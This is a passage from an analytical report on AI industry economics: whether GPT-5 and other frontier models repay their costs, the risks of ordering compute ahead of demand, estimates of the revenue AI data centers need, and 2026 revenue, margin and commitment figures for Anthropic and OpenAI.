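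Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. Because companies do not publish accounts for individual models, the test used OpenAI's total revenue over those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. On these figures, k was 0.4 and GPT-5 did not pay for itself.

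At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay the $5 billion. With a 70% margin it would have needed just under five months, which is still longer than it lasted. Competition contributed to its short life, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The $5 billion is a debatable measure of what GPT-5 cost. It includes research that helped later models, which overstates GPT-5's cost, but it leaves out OpenAI's spending before April 2025, including work on the earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 built on. Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude that AI development is a bad business, because they expect models to stay useful for longer than GPT-5 did, and because a model that loses money can still attract the customers and investors who pay for the next one. Their result does undermine the claim that models were already repaying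 their costs, at least at OpenAI in 2025.

Cheap competitors could also reduce k. Dubach reports that Qwen 3.5-35B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and charges $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Claude. Similar benchmark scores do not make two models interchangeable, and many customers were still paying for Claude in 2026. But cheaper models with similar scores limit how long a developer can charge a high price for a model that is no longer the best.

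Amodei answers that AI will probably have three or four large suppliers, as cloud computing does, because so few companies have the money and skill to enter. The outcome he has in mind is a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few competing firms each decide how much to produce and the price stays above cost. He adds that models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He concedes that the barrier to entry could disappear if AI systems learn to build new models by themselves.

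The disagreement is therefore about the gross margin that would remain once spending levels off. Suppose the developer in the first worked case keeps spending $20 billion a year on research compute and $5 billion on other costs while its annual revenue doubles to $100 billion. It would have a surplus of $25 billion a year at a 50% gross margin, but would only break even if competition had reduced the margin to 25%.

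### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

Amodei argues that profit in AI mostly reflects forecasting error, because developers order compute one or two years ahead. In his example, a developer has agreed to pay $100 billion a year for compute, and each dollar it spends on serving customers brings in three dollars. It expects to use half of the compute to serve customers, but the actual split depends on demand.

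| Sales | Compute that serves customers | Compute left for research | Profit before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion (expected) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

The developer loses money but has plenty of chips for research if sales are lower than expected, and makes a large profit but has too few chips for research if they are higher. Amodei said that Anthropic could become profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, and that a bad guess about the following year could reverse the result.

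The guess is hard because small differences in growth compound. A developer that starts with $50 billion of revenue has about $490 billion after two years if it grows 10% a month, but about $320 billion if it grows 8% a month. Growth of 10% a month is about 3.1x a year, the rate in the first tenfold case. Rao makes the same point in Phillips (2026), *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*, and says he spends 30% to 40% of his time on decisions about compute.

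Amodei is fairly confident about when the technology will arrive but much less sure when customers will pay for it. He thinks AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" could exist within one to two years, but that the trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. In his bankruptcy example, a developer orders $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, a $5 trillion commitment. He said the developer would go bankrupt if revenue arrived a year late or grew fivefold instead of tenfold.

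In the earlier worked case, the developer plans for $325 billion of revenue and orders all the computing that plan requires, $130 billion for research and $162.5 billion for inference. Other costs are $32.5 billion, so it would just break even. If revenue runs a year behind the plan, it comes to $106 billion. If inference costs shrink along with sales, as the break-even formula assumes, the developer is short by $110 billion. If it has promised to pay for the computing whether or not it uses it, it still owes the full $325 billion and is short by $219 billion, more than twice its revenue.

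If the developer keeps its spending at the same level, it breaks even a year late and has no surplus to repay the $219 billion.

The shortfall from a delay in demand depends on how fast the developer expected to grow. If it plans to break even on growth of G times a year and all its costs are fixed, a one-year delay leaves it short by 1 − 1/G of its planned revenue. That is 68% at 3.1x a year, 48% at 1.9x and 90% at the tenfold growth in Amodei's example. A developer can reduce the risk by ordering less computing. If it halved its computing and its other costs, the same delay would leave it short by $57 billion. But if demand arrived on time, the developer could serve only half of that demand unless it took chips away from research.

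Rao describes buying too much compute and buying too little as fatal mistakes. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," he said on the podcast Invest Like the Best. A company that buys too little cannot serve its customers and falls behind the frontier, which he called the "same thing". The evidence from 2026 suggests that buying too little is less dangerous.

In a memo to investors that April, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027 and argued that compute had become "a product constraint" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Kim agreed that Anthropic's caution would probably hurt it, and the company did run short of servers. Yet its annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May, according to Epoch AI, and it has since raised its plans for 2027 to 9.5 gigawatts. No frontier developer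 has yet had to cope with buying far too much compute.

Anthropic had to pay more for computing it bought at short notice, and such premiums sharply raise the revenue needed to break even. If all computing cost 25% more in the first worked case, research compute would rise to $25 billion and the margin would fall to 37.5%. The developer would then need $80 billion of revenue instead of $50 billion.

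Anthropic tries to limit both risks. It adds short-term deals to its long contracts, according to Invest Like the Best, and reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development even when customers are waiting. Rao says the company raises money mainly because its future revenue is uncertain, rather than to cover operating losses. Kahn reports that it also offers business customers lower prices if they commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. That makes revenue easier to predict but reduces the margin. In the first worked case, a 10% discount for every customer would raise the revenue needed from $50 billion to $56 billion.

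Anthropic's signed contracts require much slower growth than the tenfold cases do. In its amended filing of November 10, 2026, the company projected $451.6 billion of obligations before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year. If its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, roughly $31 billion a year, it would need average revenue of about $137 billion a year, twice its annualized revenue in that quarter. Other costs will almost certainly rise, and any new contracts will add to the total. But under these assumptions, Anthropic could pay for the compute it has already ordered even if its revenue grew much less than threefold each year.

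## Published estimates of the revenue needed

Published estimates of the revenue that AI data centers need range from $650 billion to $6 trillion a year. They differ so much partly because spending forecasts have risen quickly, and partly because some estimates include everything customers pay for AI, while others include only the part that reaches the owners of the data centers.

### Starting from chip sales

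David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published an early estimate in September 2023. *AI's $200B Question* took Nvidia's chip sales, then heading for $50 billion a year, and doubled them to cover the other costs of a data center. It doubled the result again, to $200 billion, so that the company selling the AI product would keep half of its revenue after paying for computing.

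The $200 billion is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their working life. Tom's Hardware reported the next version of the estimate, $600 billion, as an amount AI companies had to earn "per year". The lifetime and annual figures are the same only if the industry buys the same quantity of chips every year. While purchases are growing, the industry needs less each year than the latest lifetime figure, because some of the chips in use come from earlier, smaller orders.

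Cahn's estimate has grown with Nvidia's sales. It reached $600 billion in June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, and $840 billion a year later. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised it to $1.5 trillion in July 2026 and put the total for all chips bought since the launch of ChatGPT at about $3 trillion. Doubling the roughly $750 billion that the hyperscalers were expected to spend on data centers in 2026 also gives $1.5 trillion. Cahn expects the estimate based on Nvidia's sales to become too low because it leaves out other companies' chips and the rising price of memory.

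In 2023, the second doubling left no margin for the cloud company that owns the chips, as Cahn acknowledged. By 2026, it had to cover the margins of both the cloud company and the AI company. If the cloud company kept 30% of its revenue and the AI company kept 50%, $750 billion of capex would require $2.1 trillion in revenue from customers.

### Starting from investment

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025) estimates investment but gives no revenue figure. In its middle scenario, companies spend $5.2 trillion on AI data centers by 2030, enough for 125 gigawatts of new capacity, and another $1.5 trillion on data centers for ordinary computing. About 60% of the AI spending goes to chips and other computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to land and construction. AI spending is $3.7 trillion for 78 gigawatts in the low scenario and $7.9 trillion for 205 gigawatts in the high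 one.

Epoch AI estimates that an owner's costs are $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. To cover those costs, the owners of the 125 new gigawatts in McKinsey's investment estimate would need about $1.1 trillion a year from their tenants. The tenants would need more than that from their own customers.

Another consulting firm, Bain (2025), estimated that meeting demand for computing in 2030 would take $500 billion of capex a year. Cloud companies can sustain capex of about a quarter of their revenue, so Bain concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year. It estimated that the industry would fall $800 billion a year short of that even if companies moved all the computing they run themselves to the cloud and spent what AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research on new data centers.

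A year later, Bain tripled its estimate of the revenue needed. According to Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, Bain now expects capex of up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which requires $6 trillion of annual revenue at the same ratio of revenue to capex. Existing kinds of AI product would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, most of it from businesses. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, argues that higher productivity alone cannot justify the investment.

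That leaves a shortfall of at least $4.2 trillion. Bain suggests up to about $200 billion from chatbots that carry advertising, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and other automation, and $900 billion from robots and industrial simulation. These total $1.5 trillion, so about $2.7 trillion a year would have to come from products that do not exist yet.

Bain's result depends almost entirely on its ratio of capex to revenue. If the industry could sustain capex at half of its revenue, the revenue needed would fall from $6 trillion to $3 trillion. A ratio taken from cloud companies reflects those companies' growth and their spending on staff and software, and an AI data center business may differ in both.

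### Starting from a required return

JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that a 10% return on the AI investment expected through 2030 would require $650 billion of revenue a year, according to 3DTested's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. The estimate appeared in a report on how companies could finance about $5 trillion of AI spending, which Bloomberg covered in *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). J.P. Morgan Asset Management compares the $650 billion to $35 a month from every iPhone user.

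In JPMorgan's comparison, those users pay "in perpetuity", but chips wear out or become obsolete. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year. Running costs at Epoch AI's rate would add about $120 billion, for a total of $620 billion. The $650 billion seems to leave only about $30 billion a year for replacing the chips.

In the most recent major estimate, published on October 14, the research firm Gartner (2026) calculates that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of total revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Gartner warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 because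 it would not earn back its recorded value. It also expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently.

Much of Gartner's gap comes from its 2030 deadline. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of capex from 2025 through 2030, with nearly $2 trillion of it in the last year, and a data center that opens in 2030 has only months to earn revenue before the deadline. If yearly capex rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.9 trillion in 2030, and owners recover each purchase in equal payments over five years with a 12% return, those payments and running costs would total about $5.4 trillion by the end of 2030 and another $5.9 trillion afterward. Under Gartner's revenue forecast, owners would be $1.8 trillion short of the $5.4 trillion. Gartner does not expect owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032.

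### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Whose revenue | Scope | Return | Asset life | Revenue per $1 of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | $200 billion, $600 billion and $1.5 trillion over the life of one year's chips | Companies selling AI products | AI | Half of revenue left after computing | Not stated | $2 |
| McKinsey, 2025 | None given ($5.2 trillion of investment by 2030) | – | AI, with other computing listed separately | – | – | – |
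| Bain, September 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | Whole industry | AI demand, paid for partly from ordinary IT budgets | None, uses a capex ratio | Not stated | $4 |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | $650 billion a year | AI industry | AI | 10% | Unlimited | $0.65 over five years |
| Bain, September 2026 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Whole industry | AI | None, uses a capex ratio | Not stated | $4 |
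| Gartner, October 2026 | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 | Data center owners | AI | 12% | Payback by 2030 | $1.13 |

The last column assumes the industry spends a steady $1 trillion a year, which removes the effect of different spending forecasts. On that assumption, the required revenue is $2 trillion a year by Cahn's method and $4 trillion by Bain's. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, notes that Bain's and Gartner's estimates measure somewhat different things. Bain's $6 trillion is one year of revenue for the whole industry, while Gartner's $8.5 trillion is six years of income for data center owners alone, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

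### How asset life and margin change the answer

JPMorgan's estimate depends heavily on how long the chips last. The table below uses the same $5 trillion of investment and 10% return. It assumes that 60% of the money goes to chips and other hardware, as McKinsey estimates, that everything else lasts 20 years, and that running costs stay at Epoch AI's rate. The last two columns show what customers would have to pay for AI products if developers spent 70% or 50% of their revenue on computing.

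| Life of the chips | Owners' income per year | Customer payments, 70% spent on computing | Customer payments, 50% spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, for all assets | $620 billion | $880 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 7 years | $970 billion | $1.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 5 years | $1.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 3 years | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

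The same investment and return can therefore require from $620 billion to $3.1 trillion in annual revenue. Reasonable middle assumptions are that chips last five years and that companies spend 50% of revenue on computing, since Anthropic has recently spent roughly that share. These assumptions give $2.3 trillion, three and a half times JPMorgan's figure.

The margin in this table is what a developer keeps after paying for all of its computing, including research. A higher margin therefore raises the revenue needed here, although it lowers the revenue needed in the break-even condition.

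### Counting the same dollar twice

Each company that a customer's payment passes through reports what it receives as revenue, so adding up their revenues counts some of the money more than once. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a coding tool. The toolmaker pays $60 of that to an AI developer, and the developer pays $33 to a cloud company. Together the three companies report $193 of revenue, but the customer paid only $100, of which $33 was spent on computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and spent nearly $10 billion of it on computing. Adding what its computing suppliers received to Anthropic's own revenue gives nearly $27 billion, though customers paid only $17 billion.

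An analyst can avoid this by measuring revenue at one point in the chain. Cahn's requirement should be compared with what final customers pay, and Gartner's with what data center owners receive.

Forecasts of total "AI spending" measure neither amount. EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that $2.4 trillion of the forecast is for infrastructure. The other $1.65 trillion is for software and services, and that spending has to help pay for the infrastructure.

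Gartner deals with the problem by counting at most 30% of AI software, service and consumer revenue toward the data centers. Hong says this revenue will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030". That is probably the figure for 2030 alone, because 30% of a cumulative $4.4 trillion would be $1.3 trillion, far below the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects owners to receive.

Gartner's gap depends as much on the 30% share as on the sales forecast. If $3.6 trillion is 30% of the total, customers will spend about $12 trillion on AI through 2030. If half of that reached the data centers, owners would receive $6 trillion and the gap would shrink from $4.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's spending on computing exceeds half of its revenue, but Gartner's market also includes software companies and consultants that probably use much less computing per dollar of sales.

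### Estimates that spending has overtaken

Bain's 2025 estimate became outdated fastest. Bain expected the industry to need $500 billion of capex a year by 2030, but J.P. Morgan's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) shows the five hyperscalers alone on course to spend about $791 billion in 2026. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) puts the 2027 figure above $1 trillion. Some of this spending is for things other than AI, but probably not enough to bring the total below $500 billion.

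McKinsey's middle scenario also looks low now. It projected $5.2 trillion of spending on AI data centers worldwide, but analysts expect five companies alone to spend $5.3 trillion on capex by 2030, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Gartner's forecast of $7.5 trillion is close to McKinsey's high scenario.

*What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan raised its investment forecast from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in June 2026. If its revenue requirement rose in proportion, it would go from $650 billion to about $700 billion. At Gartner's level of spending, the requirement would be about $960 billion, which still excludes the cost of replacing the chips.

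Revenue has also exceeded some early assumptions. In 2023, Cahn assumed $10 billion of AI revenue each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and called these guesses extremely generous. Anthropic, which was not on Cahn's list, reached annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cahn wrote in July that AI coding had made it clearer how data centers could earn back their cost.

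### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amended filing of November 10, 2026 raised its total purchase commitments and leases from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Payments then average $117 billion a year through the end of 2030, for a total of $451.6 billion by then, and about $30 billion a year after that until 2045.

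If Anthropic's other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, average revenue of about $137 billion a year would cover everything due by the end of 2030. But those costs will probably grow with the company. If they stayed at 45% of revenue, as in that quarter, Anthropic would need $129 billion in the first twelve months and $213 billion a year after that through 2030. The higher figure is only about three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

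These figures assume that Anthropic pays everything from sales. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 17, 2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, equal to most of what it owes in the first year.

### What OpenAI has announced

In November 2025, Tunguz added up OpenAI's announced deals with seven suppliers and got $1.15 trillion through 2035. The largest were $350 billion for chips from Broadcom, $300 billion for computing from Oracle and $250 billion for computing from Microsoft. Tunguz estimated the yearly payments, with an error of 30% to 50%, and then the revenue OpenAI would need to make those payments at its target gross margins.

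| Year | Payments under the deals | Revenue implied by Tunguz | Break-even revenue, if other costs take 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $50 billion | $111 billion | $91 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion | $295 billion | $204 billion |
| 2029 | $173 billion | $577 billion | $315 billion |
| 2030 | $295 billion | $983 billion | $536 billion |

Tunguz's revenue figures are higher because he counts all of the computing as a cost of serving customers and then assumes a gross margin of up to 70%. But the deals also cover research computing, which companies normally pay for out of that margin. The last column shows the revenue OpenAI would need to cover its costs if its other expenses took the same share of revenue as Anthropic's. That column is the better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its bills. Tunguz's figures are closer to what OpenAI would earn if it met its own profit targets.

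The $1.15 trillion total also includes a mistaken figure for Nvidia. Tunguz lists $100 billion, but that is the amount Nvidia agreed to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to use at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which would cost about $350 billion at the price per gigawatt that Tunguz uses for Broadcom. But adding the full $350 billion could count some chips twice. If a cloud company such as Oracle buys some of them and rents them to OpenAI, the rent already covers their cost.

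Tunguz's yearly schedule included payments of $14 billion in 2026, but OpenAI later planned to spend about $50 billion on computing that year. Renting the capacity that OpenAI forecasts for 2027 would cost $110 billion to $160 billion a year, two to three times the payments in Tunguz's schedule. If other costs were 45% of revenue, OpenAI would need $200 billion to $290 billion a year in revenue to break even with that capacity. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027, which would be less than the rent alone.

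## How fast AI revenue is growing

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $2 billion at the start of 2024 to about $130 billion at the end of October 2026. For most of that time, it grew faster than the 2.5x to 3.1x a year that a developer needs for sales to pay for fourfold annual growth in compute. Since August 2026, it has grown slightly more slowly than that.

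### The record since 2023

OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month, and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from the start of 2024 to August 2026. The table below combines these totals with Anthropic's figures from the investment firm InterCapital and, for October, an estimate from Sacra's *Anthropic*. OpenAI's first three figures are the total minus Anthropic's share.

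| Annualized revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.0 billion | $0.09 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| Around the start of August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $80 billion | $130 billion |

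Growth in combined revenue sped up from 3.1x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025, and then to a yearly rate of 7.5x from the start of 2026 until August. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year.

However, growth slowed during 2026. Combined revenue rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, a pace of about 11x per year. It reached $105 billion four months later, a pace of 7x per year, then rose by only $25 billion over the next three months, a pace of 2.3x per year. These rates are rough because the companies and the press do not always give exact dates for their figures.

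Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated the revenue of the entire generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double counting. Most of it went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Actual and required growth

Annualizing a quarter's growth assumes that the same rate continues for four quarters. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is equivalent to about 4.6x a year (1.467^4). The previous quarter's 144% growth is equivalent to more than 35x a year, which no company could keep up for long.

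| Measure | Period | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Required, with compute growing 4x a year | – | 2.5x to 3.1x |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6x |
| Anthropic, annualized revenue | July to October 2026 | 2.3x |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | August 2025 to August 2026 | 3.1x |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | January to November 2026 | 2.6x |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | Late September to late November 2026 | 1.0x |

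Anthropic's two growth factors differ because they cover different months. The quarterly factor compares average revenue from July to September with the average from April to June, so it still includes much of the spring's rapid growth. The annualized figures are more recent but less reliable. If Sacra's October estimate is off by up to $5 billion, the yearly factor could be from 1.8x to 2.9x.

OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, a rate of about 5x a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that revenue ended November at roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and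 that the annualized revenue of its business products doubled in the third quarter.

The required revenue growth of 2.5x to 3.1x a year also assumes that the developer breaks even at the start. Anthropic roughly does, but OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. If its costs grew 3.1x a year, its revenue would have to grow about 5.5x a year for it to break even 1.7 years later. If revenue grew more slowly, OpenAI would need investors' money for longer.

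### Annualized and booked revenue

Some companies base annualized revenue on a single day's sales. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own figure. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

For a fast-growing company, annualized revenue is much higher than the revenue it books for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $9 billion but booked $4.6 billion that year. OpenAI ended the year with annualized revenue of about $21 billion and booked $13.1 billion. Comparing annualized revenue with a past year's costs therefore makes a developer look closer to profit than it was.

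Anthropic's annualized revenue figures are broadly consistent with its later accounts. Its booked revenue for the second quarter, multiplied by four, is $46 billion, close to the annualized $47 billion it reported in late May. The same calculation for the third quarter gives $68 billion, which is between its July and October annualized figures. OpenAI has not published quarterly accounts that would allow the same check.

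Even an accurate annualized figure does not guarantee future sales. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions provided the rest. At the end of September, its customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June but only about a fifth of its annualized revenue.

### Sales through cloud companies

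Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company, which keeps part of the payment. In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. OpenAI had shown investors the higher number to make its sales comparable with Anthropic's. A source also told Reuters that the September figure was almost $50 billion (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*).

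If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

The mix-up matters most when measuring growth. OpenAI's revenue grew about 25% in roughly a month from $40 billion in August, but using the mistaken September figure would put that growth at 75%.

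More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Anthropic does not disclose how much each company keeps. If they kept 20% of those sales on average, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $63 billion by OpenAI's method, which excludes their share, instead of $68 billion. The lower figure is better to compare with Anthropic's compute bill, because Anthropic cannot spend the cloud companies' share on chips.

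The choice of accounting method has little effect on either company's growth rate as long as the share of its sales made through partners stays about the same. But the $130 billion total includes all of Anthropic's sales through partners and only part of the other company's. If both used Anthropic's method, the total would be around $150 billion.

### Who Anthropic's customers are

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer provided more than 10%. In the third quarter the top five provided 21%, so the company is becoming less dependent on them. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months and together provided 74% of revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

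Large customers can leave quickly, especially if Anthropic starts to compete with them. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, which sells AI contract review. Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. It would lose some of that revenue if it enforced its rules more strictly.

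The filing does not show how many tokens Anthropic sells or what it earns on each. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require these figures, much as oil producers are required to report barrels and prices. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much growth comes from more usage and how much from customers moving to more expensive models.

### Margins, losses and cash

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion directly on serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Kahn. That is a gross margin of about 85%, far higher than outsiders had expected. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated about 44% for the second quarter from data on Anthropic's computing. After paying for all of its computing, including research, Anthropic kept 52% of revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third, which is closer to PitchBook's estimate.

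The 85% margin is probably generous. It depends on how Anthropic divides the cost of shared chips between customers and research, and on where the cloud companies' cut appears in the accounts. If they keep 20% and Anthropic counts this as a sales expense, counting it as a cost of serving customers instead would lower the margin to about 77%. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would look closely at how Anthropic classifies sales through cloud companies.

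The lower end of the required growth range, 2.5x a year, assumes that a developer raises its margin from 50% to 70%. Anthropic's margin is already too high for that. Even raising it from 85% to 100% would reduce the revenue Anthropic needs by only 15%, so its sales have to grow almost as fast as its costs. That means about 3.1x a year if its compute grows at the usual pace, and 4x if its compute spending keeps growing fourfold.

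Anthropic's costs grew faster than its sales in the third quarter. Compute costs rose 77% from the previous quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. The loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which also leaves out stock-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%, as Nolan reports.

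Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. If usage had been the same without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

The cash figures look better. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. The nine-month total was $6.6 billion, which implies $2.7 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion of interest over the nine months, more than its $1.3 billion operating loss. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was non-cash charges on convertible notes and similar contracts.

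Anthropic's profits will become harder to compare with those of earlier years. It used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. It accounts for these leases more like an investment and spreads out the cost.

OpenAI's finances are much weaker. The best source is its audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. About 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank.

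In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to Landymore. That is more than a full quarter's revenue even at September's pace. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate.

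### One jump or several

You and Bye offer two explanations for revenue growth in 2026. One is that coding agents may have become useful enough for everyday work around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which set off a single wave of adoption. In that case, growth would slow once most programmers use them. OpenAI's growth slowed in a similar way after ChatGPT's release, with revenue growing more than tenfold in 2023 and about threefold in 2024.

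Alternatively, coding agents may be one step in a series. Later models might complete large projects on their own or take over office work outside programming, and each new ability would lead to another surge in spending. The explanations differ on whether a better model creates new demand or mostly improves a product that its likely buyers already have.

Most of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Total revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the retention figure covers all customers over the same period, customers from a year earlier account for roughly three quarters of current sales. They found much more for Claude to do, which fits the idea that better models create demand. It also fits a one-time expansion,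 in which companies try coding agents with a few programmers and then give them to everyone.

Models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Azhar infers that new models are the key to growth. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because customers usually switch to the newest model when it comes out, so the share would be high even if total revenue had stopped growing.

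The quality of new models affects how revenue is divided between developers. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on several Opus models that customers disliked, while OpenAI's models were improving, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's revenue then stalled after early testers criticized GPT-6.2. The two companies' combined revenue is a better test of demand for AI, because it does not change when customers move from one to the other. Its growth fell to 2.3x a year even though both companies were releasing new models.

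There are some signs of saturation. People at OpenAI attribute the flat revenue to customers no longer increasing their spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described growing corporate resistance to the cost of AI and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which "the value didn't arrive" after they invested. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Yet revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about half in the following quarter, so complaints about cost did not reliably predict what companies would spend.

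Earlier signs of a slowdown also proved misleading. Early in 2026, Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed since July 2025, to 7x a year. Anthropic projected growth of 4x or less for 2026, and OpenAI budgeted for about 2.2x. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose almost 9x in ten months, and OpenAI's rose 2.4x in eleven months. So one slow autumn is not enough to show that the market is close to saturation.

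### What each explanation predicts for 2027

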